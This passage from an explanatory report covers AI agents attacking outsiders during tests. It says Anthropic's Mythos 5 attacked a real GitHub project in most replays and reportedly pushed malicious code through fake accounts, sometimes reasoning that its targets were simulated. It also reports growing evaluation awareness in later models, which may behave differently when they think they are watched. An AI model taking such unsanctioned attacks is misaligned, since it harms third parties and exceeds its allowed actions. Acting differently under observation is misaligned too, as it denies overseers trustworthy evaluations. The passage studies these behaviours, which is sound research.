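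Serious attacks on outsiders also appear to be uncommon in tests. In the institute's challenge, 112 of the 122 runs involved no unsanctioned action, including 34 of the 43 with Mythos 5. Anthropic searched its own records after four other incidents in which a misconfigured test had connected its models to the Internet. Its first scan flagged 9.2 million transcripts for closer review, and Anthropic found no further cases as severe as those four. A Claude model reviewed them, so the result depends on how well one model recognises misconduct by another. The search also covered only cases with signs of Internet access.

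In Anthropic's replays from the same starting point, Mythos 5 attacked 83% of the time, while three other models attacked between 0 and 13% of the time (Kumari, *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*). Newer models attacked less but more often said they were being tested. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test explains the improvement.

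If training has made these agents more careful, they should also be more careful with strangers outside the laboratory. If they hold back because they suspect they are being tested, they may behave worse when they think nobody is watching. Suspecting a test doesn't always make an agent hold back, though, since Mythos 5 used the idea that its targets were simulated as a reason to attack them.

Evaluation awareness is becoming more common in Anthropic's models. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) discusses a measurement based on both the models' internal activity and their words. Reviewers look for signs that a model treats its situation as a test and that this affects a substantive choice. They found these signs in 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

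These figures measure how often awareness affected a choice, but not whether it made the choice better or worse. cheema criticises Anthropic for giving little or no estimate of the effect's direction or size. One way to measure the effect would be to run the same situation twice, once with the model's internal signs of awareness suppressed, and compare how often the model attacks.
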